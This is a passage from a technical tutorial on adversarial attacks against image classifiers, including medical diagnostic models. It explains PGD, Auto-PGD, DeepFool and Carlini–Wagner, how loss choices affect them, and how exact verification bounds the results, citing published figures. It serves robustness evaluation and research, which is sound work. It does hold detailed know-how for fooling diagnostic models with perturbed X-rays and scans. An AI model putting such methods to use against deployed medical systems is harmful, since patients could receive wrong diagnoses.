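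It is not obvious that this update is correct. When the weights change, the worst perturbation changes too, yet the update treats δ as fixed. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives conditions under which that is allowed. If the loss has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights, and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then the gradient of the worst-case loss is simply

∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

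The theorem therefore supports training on the maximiser δ*, but it gives no method for finding δ* and no reason to think that PGD has found it.

When several perturbations tie for the maximum, training on just one of them can increase the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues claimed in a corollary that any maximiser gives a direction that lowers this loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) disproved it in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*. Cevher gives a counterexample with a single weight θ, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and a loss of θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ ties for the maximum. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so gradient descent lowers θ, but |θ| rises in both directions from zero. The corollary's proof assumed that if the worst-case loss rises in one direction, it must fall in the opposite one, which is false at a kink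 like this.

The theorem also requires an exact maximum, which PGD rarely guarantees. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading when the attack stops far short of the maximum. The online tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* says that, in practice, training works better the closer the attack gets to the maximum. It also explains that without random starts during training, the network can learn to have a shallow gradient exactly at the training images and a steep one right next to them.

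The theoretical flaw seems to matter little in practice. Latorre and colleagues designed an update that follows the full theorem, and it improved robustness faster early in training for some networks with smooth activations. For ReLU networks with batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales its inputs, ordinary PGD training still worked better, and they know of no theory that explains why.

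### The restart experiment and the first-order conjecture

No proof shows that PGD comes close to the maximum loss, so Mądry and colleagues looked for experimental evidence. They took five images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and five from CIFAR-10, and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

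The runs ended at different perturbations, which were about as far apart as random points within the budget, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. The loss dipped along the straight line between two of them but stayed well above the loss at a random point. This suggests that the loss has many separate peaks of similar height.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find significantly higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. Such attacks are called first-order because they use first derivatives. If the conjecture is right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all first-order attacks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist but thought first-order methods would struggle to find them.

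The experiment is good evidence about what further restarts of PGD would find, but weaker evidence about the true maximum. If 100,000 independent random starts all miss a higher peak, then with 95% confidence the starting points that lead to it fill less than 0.003% of the budget region. A region that small can still be wide in every direction, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels. A cube half as wide as the budget region in every pixel fills only about 10⁻²³⁶ of it, so random starts would practically never land there. Ten small images are also limited evidence for a claim about networks in general.

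Similar losses can also mean different answers. With two classes, the answer flips when the loss passes 0.69, so runs that end at 0.65 and 0.75 have nearly the same loss but only the second succeeds. Restarts did matter in tests of an adversarially trained MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Steps per run | Accuracy with 1 start | Accuracy with 20 starts |
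|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) later attacked two of the published networks from Mądry's group with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On the CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy under attack from the reported 47.04% to 44.75%. On the MNIST network, it left accuracy at 90.57%, above the reported 89.62%, but a random search that uses no gradients reduced accuracy to 88.56%. The conjecture was therefore roughly right for these two networks, to within two or three percentage points. The random search result is outside the conjecture's scope because the attack was not first-order, but it shows that resistance to gradient attacks can overstate robustness.

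### Step size and number of steps

PGD's settings matter when the model has been trained to resist attacks, because a badly configured attack makes such a model look more robust than it is. They hardly matter for an undefended model, such as the diagnostic classifiers that Finlayson and colleagues defeated completely.

A step size can be too small for the number of steps. A pixel that starts at −ε must move 2ε to reach +ε. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, which can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but 2ε was 0.6. Some pixels therefore could not cross the full range, which may partly explain why 100 steps did better. A step size that is too large causes the kind of oscillation seen in the two-pixel example. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) found in *WITCHCRAFT* that iterative attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to the step size, and proposed drawing it at random.

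More steps do not make up for a poor step size. Croce and Hein tested seven fixed step sizes by running PGD for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained networks, and the loss tended to level off at a lower value than Auto-PGD reached. They concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

In Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the number of steps. The step size starts at 2ε, so that a single step can cross the whole budget, and the algorithm reviews it at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The algorithm halves the step size in either of two cases:

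- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After the step size is halved, the search continues from the best perturbation found so far. Each update adds three quarters of the new step to a quarter of the previous update, which dampens sudden reversals in direction. The large early steps explore the range of allowed perturbations, and the small later steps refine the best one found.

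Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The following table gives the average accuracy under attack, with three losses, for Auto-PGD and the fixed-step version that most often did best. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss | Fixed step of ε/4, with momentum | Auto-PGD |
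|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Adapting the step size gained one or two percentage points, while replacing cross-entropy gained between four and five and a half.

### The choice of loss

The gradient of cross-entropy can vanish when the model is confidently right, because the factors that come from the class probabilities are all close to zero. Multiplying the logits of 2 and 0 in the earlier X-ray example by 100 leaves the model's answer unchanged but lowers the probability of "healthy" to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so every pixel's gradient becomes zero and PGD stops changing the image. Croce and Hein found a published defence in which almost all gradients vanished in this way. Dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work, so part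 of its apparent robustness was gradient masking.

The margin loss is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. An attack lowers this loss until it turns negative, and its gradient does not fade as the model grows more confident. The loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change this ratio. However, the ratio needs a third logit, so it does not work for a two-class model such as "melanoma" versus "benign".

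In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora instead reflect the training loss about the origin, so the attack maximises −ℓ(−m), where ℓ(m) is the loss at margin m. For the logistic loss, this function is steepest when the model is confidently right, which is where the usual loss flattens. This let them prove that the PGD attack converges, though only for two-layer networks.

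With three or more classes, cross-entropy can also favour a perturbation that fails over one that succeeds, because it depends only on the probability of the true class, which can be low while still being the highest. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example from a ten-class network. One perturbation reduced the true class to 30% and spread the rest over the other nine classes, the largest of which got 20%. The loss was 1.20, but the network still classified the image correctly. Another perturbation of the same image left the true class at 35% but raised a wrong class to 57%, so the attack succeeded with a lower loss of 1.06. In their tests on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, PGD missed between 1.5% and 3% of images for this reason. This problem cannot occur with two classes, because a loss above 0.69 then always means a wrong answer, but it could affect a model that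 sorts diabetic eye disease into five grades.

One remedy is the best targeted attack, which Cevher describes. It runs once per wrong class, each time maximising that class's logit minus the true class's logit, and keeps the largest result. If every run found its exact maximum, the attack would succeed whenever an adversarial image exists within the budget. On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 46.74% under 10 steps of PGD, 45.91% under 40 steps and 43.64% under this attack with 10 steps. However, the attack needs nine runs for ten classes. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to training in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. They argue against the usual setup, in which the attack maximises the same loss that training minimises.

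Liu and colleagues propose a different remedy, sequential difference maximisation (SDM), which changes the loss during the attack. The first stage lowers the probability of the true class. Each later stage lowers another of the highest-ranked probabilities, so that the probability concentrates in a single wrong class. On one network, PGD failed on 190 images where a Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded, and SDM failed on only 20 of them.

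Much of SDM's advantage under an L∞ budget seems to come from dropping cross-entropy rather than from the staged design. Averaged over four adversarially trained versions of one CIFAR-10 network, PGD succeeded on 49.3% of images, Auto-PGD on 50.1%, a Carlini–Wagner attack held to the same budget on 52.5% and SDM on 54.3%. The staged design looks more valuable under an L2 budget, where SDM beat PGD by about six points and the Carlini–Wagner attack did worse than PGD. Liu and colleagues rate SDM as comparable to AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that includes Auto-PGD. They chose SDM's number of cycles, stages and steps by trial on photographs and warn that new architectures or data sets may need different values. This presumably applies to X-rays and retinal images.

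## Searching for the smallest perturbation: L-BFGS, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner

PGD searches for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed budget, whereas minimum-perturbation attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. They produce a distance for each image, and the distances for a set of images give the model's accuracy at every budget. For example, if four correctly classified images have smallest perturbations of 0.5, 1, 2 and 6 grey levels, the model still classifies two of them correctly at a budget of 1.5 grey levels and one at a budget of 3.

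The reversed problem is harder for a gradient method. A projection can easily enforce a perturbation budget, but the requirement that the model predict a different class is either met or not, so it has no useful gradient. The L-BFGS attack, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack differ mainly in what they replace this requirement with.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. They chose a wrong class t and solved

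minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t) over δ, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The loss here is low when the model predicts t, so the attack lowers it. The constant c weights the distance term. If c is very large, leaving the image unchanged minimises the objective. If c is tiny, distance hardly matters and the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for several values of c. The smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still produces class t, although the paper describes a search for the smallest c.

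For each value of c, Szegedy and colleagues ran L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that scales its steps using an estimate of the function's curvature from its last few gradients. They used a version that keeps each pixel value within set limits. On a large classifier of photographs, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, a root-mean-square change of about 1.7 grey levels.

### DeepFool on a straight boundary

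Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a case with an exact answer. Suppose a two-class model has an affine score, f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign gives the class. The images with a score of zero form a flat boundary, and the shortest way to a flat surface is the perpendicular:

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

For a two-pixel image with weights (3, 4) and a score of 2, the weight vector has length 5, so the smallest L2 perturbation that brings the score to zero has length 2/5 = 0.4. This perturbation is −(2/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.24, −0.32), which changes the score by −0.72 − 1.28 = −2.

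Under the L∞ norm, both pixels can move by the full amount without increasing the perturbation's size. The smallest perturbation lowers both pixels by |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2/7 ≈ 0.286. The L2 solution is larger under this norm because it changes the second pixel by 0.32.

These are the same directions as in the one-step attacks, the gradient for L2 and its sign for L∞. FGSM takes a step of a preset size, while DeepFool calculates the distance to the boundary.

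### DeepFool on a curved boundary

For a neural network, DeepFool replaces the score with its linear approximation at the current image, moves to a point where that approximation is zero, and repeats the process from there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is a form of Newton's method for finding the root of an equation.

Suppose the score in the example has an extra curved term:

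f(δ₁, δ₂) = 2 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ + 5δ₁²

The gradient is (3 + 10δ₁, 4), so DeepFool's first jump is the same as before.

| Step | δ after the step | Score | L2 length of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | (−0.240, −0.320) | 0.288 | 0.400 |
| 2 | (−0.251, −0.390) | 0.0006 | 0.464 |

After two steps the image is almost at the boundary, but further steps would only bring the score closer to zero without making it negative. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02, which moves the image across the boundary and, in the example, changes the score to −0.03.

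The nearest point on this boundary is (−0.153, −0.415), at a distance of 0.442, so DeepFool's perturbation is 5% longer than necessary even before the final stretch. Each jump takes the shortest route from the current image, not from the original one, so the combined jumps may not be the shortest route overall. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the optimum.

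With more than two classes, there is one boundary for each wrong class. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the two classes' logits by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then moves towards the nearest boundary. Each step needs a gradient for every class considered, so it takes more computation for a model with many diagnoses.

On four small networks, DeepFool's perturbations were 4% to 23% shorter than those from L-BFGS. DeepFool took between 0.05 and 1.1 seconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than 2 seconds on the fastest network and more than 50 on the slowest. On GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 length for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison is less fair than the one with L-BFGS because FGSM is designed for the L∞ norm, and the test used one ε for all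 images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack and its seven losses

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the penalty and tested each part of it. Their immediate purpose was to break defensive distillation, a training method that had stopped earlier attacks. They put the constant on the loss instead of the distance:

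minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) over δ

Here f is meant to be zero or less exactly when the model predicts the target class t. Many functions fit that description, and Carlini and Wagner compared seven of them on 1,000 cases from MNIST. The following table gives the results for randomly chosen target classes.

| What the loss measures | Average L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target class | 4.35 | 100% |
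| Probability margin, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| Probability margin, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Logit margin, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
| Logit margin, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% |

The averages cover only successful attacks, so the 3.22 for the probability margin comes from the easier 44% of cases. Among the losses whose attacks always succeeded, the logit margin with a cut-off gave the smallest perturbations. The largest came from cross-entropy, which had been the usual choice until then.

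Carlini and Wagner explain the result by the balance between the distance and loss terms. A single constant c weights the loss throughout the search, so the gradient of the loss should stay roughly constant. Logits come close to meeting this condition. Along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The gradient of the target's probability, however, was about one millionth near the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial image. If the loss uses this probability, c must be enormous for the image to change at all, and once it has changed, the same c makes the search ignore distance.

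This explanation fits the losses that use the probability directly, but fits cross-entropy less well. While the model is confident in another class, the derivative of the target's cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is close to −1, which is not small. A likelier problem is that cross-entropy keeps falling after the class has changed, so the search can lower the loss by pushing the image further past the boundary than necessary.

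### Valid pixels, the optimiser and the constant c

Carlini and Wagner kept pixels valid by a change of variable. Instead of searching over δ, they searched over a list of unrestricted numbers w and set each pixel to

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives a mid-grey pixel and w = 2 gives 0.98. A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so the implementation stretches the range very slightly. A small change in w also has less effect on pixels near either extreme. It moves a pixel at 0.98 about 13 times less than one at 0.5, which could matter for the black surround of a retinal photograph.

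The alternatives to the change of variable were to clip the pixels after each step, as PGD does, or to clip them inside the function being minimised. Clipping inside the function can leave a pixel stuck beyond the limit, where its gradient is zero. With the logit margin and random targets, the average distance was 3.47 for the change of variable, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the function. The change of variable was therefore convenient but not essential. Its main advantage is that it works with any optimiser, including those with momentum, which clipping would disrupt.

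The optimiser was Adam, which sets a separate step size for each variable using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum gave equally good perturbations but took longer.

Since c now multiplies the loss, a larger c gives distance less weight. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew longer. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of a modified binary search. They found that this c gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%, where the best is the shortest perturbation the same attack found with any c. These figures therefore show how well the search chose c, but they don't measure the gap to the true minimum.

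The search treats pixel values as continuous, but a stored 8-bit image allows only 256 levels. Rounding can undo a perturbation that only just crosses the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner rounded every image before counting it as a success and, if rounding had undone the attack, adjusted single pixels to restore the wrong class.

The L∞ norm needed a different distance term, because its gradient involves only the most changed pixel. Reducing that pixel's change makes another pixel's change the largest, and the search alternates between the two. Carlini and Wagner penalised every pixel whose change exceeded a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% after each success. For the L0 norm, they ran the L2 attack repeatedly and each time froze the pixel that contributed least.

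Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with DeepFool by running their own attack against many wrong classes and keeping the closest result. Its average distance was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.32 on large photographs, compared with 2.11 and 0.91 for DeepFool. This is a clear improvement, although DeepFool had only one run per image. Under the L∞ norm, their attack was little or no better than existing methods. On CIFAR-10, repeated FGSM steps gave a smaller average change (0.0078) than the new attack (0.0092).

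### The confidence parameter κ

The final form of the loss has one more constant:

f(x′) = max( highest other logit − logit of t, −κ )

With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the target class's logit equals the highest of the other logits. From then on, only the distance term has a gradient, and it pulls the image back towards the original. The attack therefore ends at the decision boundary, where the model gives two classes equal probability. With a positive κ, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit leads by κ. For a two-class X-ray model, a lead of 0 means a probability of 50% for the wrong class, a lead of 2 means 88% and a lead of 5 means 99.3%. A larger lead requires a larger perturbation.

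Carlini and Wagner introduced κ for transfer attacks, reasoning that an image far past one model's boundary is more likely to be past another's. Between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the transfer rate rose to nearly 100% as κ increased from 0 to about 20. A κ of 20 can't be assumed to work the same way for other models, because κ is measured in logits, whose scale differs between networks.

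Adversarial images that end at the boundary also tend to have large input gradients. When a two-class model is 99% sure of its answer, cross-entropy contributes a factor of 0.01 to the input gradient, but at the boundary this factor is 0.5. Li, Wang and Wu (2020) found in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* that images from DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack had much larger input gradients than ordinary images, which made them easy to detect. Images from L∞ attacks could not be separated from ordinary images in this way, probably because these attacks use their whole perturbation budget and end far from the boundary.

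### In what sense the penalty is equivalent

Carlini and Wagner call the penalised problem equivalent to the original one because some value of c gives both the same solution. Half of this claim is easy to prove when the logit margin is cut off at zero. Suppose δ* minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ) and produces the target class, so that its penalty is zero. Any other perturbation that produces the target class also has zero penalty, so if one were shorter than δ*, its total would be lower, contradicting the assumption that δ* is a minimiser.

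The other half is that some c makes the minimiser produce the target class at all. This is true if the margin grows at least in proportion to the distance from the target's region. The affine example meets this condition. For a perturbation of length r straight towards the boundary, the total is

r² + c · max(0, 2 − 5r)

If c is below 0.16, the minimum is at r = 2.5c, which falls short of the boundary. For any c of at least 0.16, the minimum is at r = 0.4, the exact answer.

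An exact solver would therefore return the same perturbation for every sufficiently large c. In Carlini and Wagner's experiment, perturbations grew longer once c exceeded 1, so the cause must be the gradient search, not the penalised problem. Cross-entropy does not guarantee the same perturbation even with an exact solver, because nothing in its formula identifies the decision boundary. Szegedy and colleagues noted that their penalty method would be exact for convex losses, but neural network losses are not convex.

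Gradient search on a non-convex function can end in a local minimum, so an adversarial image found by any of these attacks gives only an upper bound on the true minimum distance. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) states this for every current minimum-norm attack. A large average distance can therefore result from either a robust model or a poor search.

### What exact verification adds

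Exact methods can find the smallest adversarial perturbation for small networks. In principle, a solver can check every linear piece of a ReLU network, but a network with 70 units can have up to 10²¹ pieces. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial image within a given L∞ budget is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

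Carlini, Katz and colleagues ran such a solver on a digit-classification network with fewer than 100 hidden units (*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, 2017), testing ten images with all nine wrong classes for each. The solver started from the Carlini–Wagner result and narrowed the range of possible distances until its width was below 0.001.

| Training | Norm | Cases solved, out of 90 | Carlini–Wagner distance | Proven minimum | Average reduction |
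|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | L∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | L1 (sum of all changes) | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack was therefore close to optimal on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance it found. For the ordinary network, the average gap may be an underestimate, because the solver finished only 38 of the 90 cases before running out of time. The Carlini–Wagner distance averaged 0.063 over all 90, so the solved cases were mostly those with nearby boundaries.

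Carlini and colleagues traced the failures to local minima. A small first step towards the true minimum was enough for gradient descent to find it, while random first steps helped little. This supports the concern that the many random starts in Mądry's restart experiment could all have missed a better solution. Failures also clustered by image. For one picture of a 9, the true minimum perturbations for the various wrong classes were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found.

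Combining attacks narrows the gap. When Marro and Lombardi took the best result from a pool of seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the average overestimate was between 2.04% and 4.65%.

Exact distances also make it possible to compare models without relying on an attack. On the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average proven minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used another exact method to find the true accuracy under attack of some small networks. It also showed that PGD fails mostly on images whose minimum distance is just inside the budget.

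For larger networks, it takes less computation to enclose each ReLU in a simpler convex shape and calculate a guaranteed lower limit on the distance. These limits can be very loose. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that on ten digits, the limits for ordinary and adversarially trained networks were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances PGD found. Tighter versions of the same approach did not close the gap. None of these studies involves a network as large as the ResNet-50 models common in diagnosis, so we can't infer from them how far a published distance for such a model is from the true minimum.

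### The "CW" attack in medical papers

Some medical papers use the name "CW" for a different procedure. Ma and colleagues define their CW attack as PGD on the margin loss within a fixed L∞ budget. It keeps the logit margin and κ from the original attack but drops the distance term, the constant c and the change of variable. Its results are success rates at a given ε, whereas the original attack produces distances.

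For a two-class model, the cross-entropy and margin losses lead to almost the same attack. Cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, so its gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by a negative number. Raising the cross-entropy and lowering the margin therefore mean changing each pixel in the same direction. The runs can differ only because of their starting points, the stop at −κ, or a vanishing cross-entropy gradient. If a melanoma classifier fails under both "PGD" and "CW" attacks of this kind, the second result adds very little to the first.

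### Cost compared with PGD

When Carlini and Wagner tested the seven losses, they ran 10,000 Adam steps for each of 20 values of c, or 200,000 steps per image and target class. The PGD attack that Finlayson and colleagues ran on diagnostic models used 20 steps. The full search is rarely necessary, since in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps. Carlini and Wagner reported that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than repeated FGSM steps. No run took more than a few minutes per image.

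A single PGD run covers only one budget, however, so to find a distance, PGD must run at several budgets until it locates the smallest one that works. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared the two families on this basis, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each attack by how closely it matched the smallest distance that any tested attack found, with 100% for a perfect match. The scores below are for CIFAR-10, and where the paper lists two published versions of DeepFool, the lower score is given.

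| Attack | Norm | Score | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN (decoupled direction and norm), a newer minimum-norm attack | L2 | 92.9% | 1,996 |
| Auto-PGD with a search over budgets | L2 | 92.9% | 1,530 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 32.3% | 1,610 |
| Auto-PGD with a search over budgets | L∞ | 97.5% | 1,530 |
| FGSM with a search over budgets | L∞ | 62.9% | 60 |
| Carlini–Wagner | L∞ | 62.5% | 1,961 |
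| DeepFool | L∞ | 46.8% | 257 |

Auto-PGD, designed for fixed budgets, matched the best minimum-norm attack under L2 and easily beat the older ones under L∞. The limit of 2,000 passes disadvantaged the Carlini–Wagner attack, because Cinà and colleagues had to fit its whole search for c within that limit. DeepFool's weakness is that it stops once it crosses the boundary, without trying to shorten the perturbation. Another version of its L2 attack scored 40.6% with about 510 passes.

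Newer methods avoid the search for c by adjusting a radius during a single run. Scionis and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD so that the radius shrinks after each success and grows after each failure. They then combined several such attacks, but did not include DeepFool or the Carlini–Wagner attack. Under L2, a combination limited to 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 adversarially trained networks, judged over the whole range of perturbation budgets. AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 passes for a single budget.

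## How the loss and the constraint change for X-rays, segmentation and 3D scans

The attacks described so far assume a model that picks one class per image, but many diagnostic models don't work that way. A chest X-ray model usually gives a separate answer for each of a dozen or more findings, and a segmentation model classifies every pixel. Backpropagation works the same way for these models, but the attack needs a different loss and the test a different definition of success. The constraint also needs more care, because the pixel values in a medical file often go through several conversions before they reach the model.

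### Several findings in one X-ray

Softmax makes the class probabilities add up to 1, which does not suit a patient with both fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Multi-label models instead apply a sigmoid function to each logit separately:

pₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ))

The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, added up over the findings, where yₖ is 1 if finding k is present and 0 if it is absent:

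L = −Σₖ [ yₖ ln pₖ + (1 − yₖ) ln(1 − pₖ) ]

As with softmax, the derivative of L with respect to each logit is pₖ − yₖ, so an attack that raises L lowers the logits of the findings that are present and raises the others. The input gradient sums these effects, so changing one pixel may help the attack on one finding and hinder it on another.

One perturbation can raise the total loss more than another and still make fewer answers wrong. Suppose an X-ray shows two findings but not a third, and the logits are 2, 1 and −2, so all three answers are right at a threshold of 50%. A perturbation that lowers the first logit to −4 and leaves the others alone raises the loss from 0.57 to 4.46, but makes only one answer wrong. Moving the logits to −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 makes all three answers wrong with a loss of only 2.92. Whoever runs the test has to decide whether success means changing any finding, one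 particular finding or all of them, and then choose a loss to match.

Even with one label per image, an attack's success can be measured in more than one way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, report both accuracy and the fooling ratio, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes. In one test on a model for diabetic eye disease, accuracy fell from 89.0% to zero while the fooling ratio was 90.5%. The extra 1.5 percentage points were images that went from one wrong grade to another.

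### The chest X-ray evaluation

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* that robustness rankings depend on the data, the architecture and the measure. They reviewed 16 earlier papers and found that each used a single collection of chest X-rays and nine reduced the task to two classes. Their own study covers three collections, seven models and 18 diseases.

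The true labels are also uncertain, because radiologists disagree and some datasets use software to extract labels from written reports. One of the three, CheXpert, has a separate value for "uncertain". Ghamizi and colleagues therefore used top-k accuracy, the share of the label's k highest-ranked findings that are also among the model's k highest-ranked findings. The table gives some of their results for white-box PGD with 25 steps and a budget of 1/255. All six models are DenseNet-121s trained on different data.

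| Training data | Top-1, NIH images | Top-1, PadChest images | Top-3, NIH images | Top-3, PadChest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 3.3% | 21.4% | 13.9% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 19.5% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 12.1% | 34.9% | 53.6% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 17.5% | 27.9% | 49.3% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 7.2% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest combined | 4.8% | 8.6% | 32.1% | 37.7% |

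The NIH model ranks first in the first column and second to last in the second. The effect of architecture is also inconsistent. Of two models trained on the combined data, DenseNet-121 had the higher top-1 accuracy on NIH images and ResNet-50 had the higher top-1 accuracy on PadChest images. Ghamizi and colleagues also conclude that mixing collections makes models less robust, but the combined model has the second-highest top-3 accuracy on NIH images.

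The study is a good warning against ranking models on one test, but it is weaker evidence that some of them resist attack. It gives no top-k accuracies for unaltered images, so a low score may reflect a poor ranking before the attack. The source of the perturbation also made surprisingly little difference. The NIH model scored 13.8% under an attack with its own gradients and just under 16% under attacks from each of the other models. The combined model scored lower under other models' perturbations (about 2.4%) than under its own (4.8%), although a white-box attack should be stronger. Top-3 accuracy is also a problem for X-rays with one labelled finding, because they have no true second or third finding to compare with.

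Ghamizi and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at implausible diagnoses. They used the NIH labels to work out how rarely each other finding occurs with the model's top-ranked finding, then used targeted PGD to push the output towards the rarest ones. Their risk score multiplies each finding's predicted value by its rarity and adds up the results. Under this attack, the NIH model's top-1 accuracy fell from 13.8% to 2.7%. Much of its apparent robustness therefore came from the choice of objective. The measures were again inconsistent, as the RSNA model had the lowest mean squared error of the six but a top-3 accuracy of 0%.

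Rarity is only a rough measure of harm. Ghamizi and colleagues note that confusing two diseases does less harm when they need similar treatment, even though such diseases may seldom occur together.

### Segmentation

A segmentation model outlines an organ or a lesion by assigning a class to every pixel. If A is the set of pixels in the true outline and B the set in the predicted one, the two usual measures of overlap are

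Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

IoU (intersection over union) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If both outlines contain 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the Dice score is 0.80 and the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. The share of correctly classified pixels is less informative. If a lesion covers 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels, a model that marks no lesion pixels classifies 99% of the image correctly but has a Dice score of 0.

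The simplest segmentation attack adds up a classification loss over all output pixels and raises the total. The resulting outline may be so ragged that anyone can see that something is wrong. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, instead aimed for a believable wrong answer, an outline taken from another image. Their Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack updates the perturbation by

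δₙ₊₁ = δₙ + αₙ · ∇ Σⱼ sⱼ

where sⱼ is the model's score for the target class at output pixel j. The sum includes only the pixels that do not yet have their target class. Without this restriction, the attack keeps pushing pixels that are already where it wants them, and these can dominate the gradient. As more pixels match, fewer contribute and the gradient shrinks, so the attack increases the multiplier αₙ in line with the IoU between the current prediction and the target.

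Ozbulak and colleagues tested this on two tasks, outlining the optic disc in retinal photographs and outlining skin lesions, with 1,000 adversarial images for each. IoU here measures overlap with the attacker's target, so a high IoU means the attack worked.

| Attack | Optic disc: IoU | Optic disc: L2 | Skin lesion: IoU | Skin lesion: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
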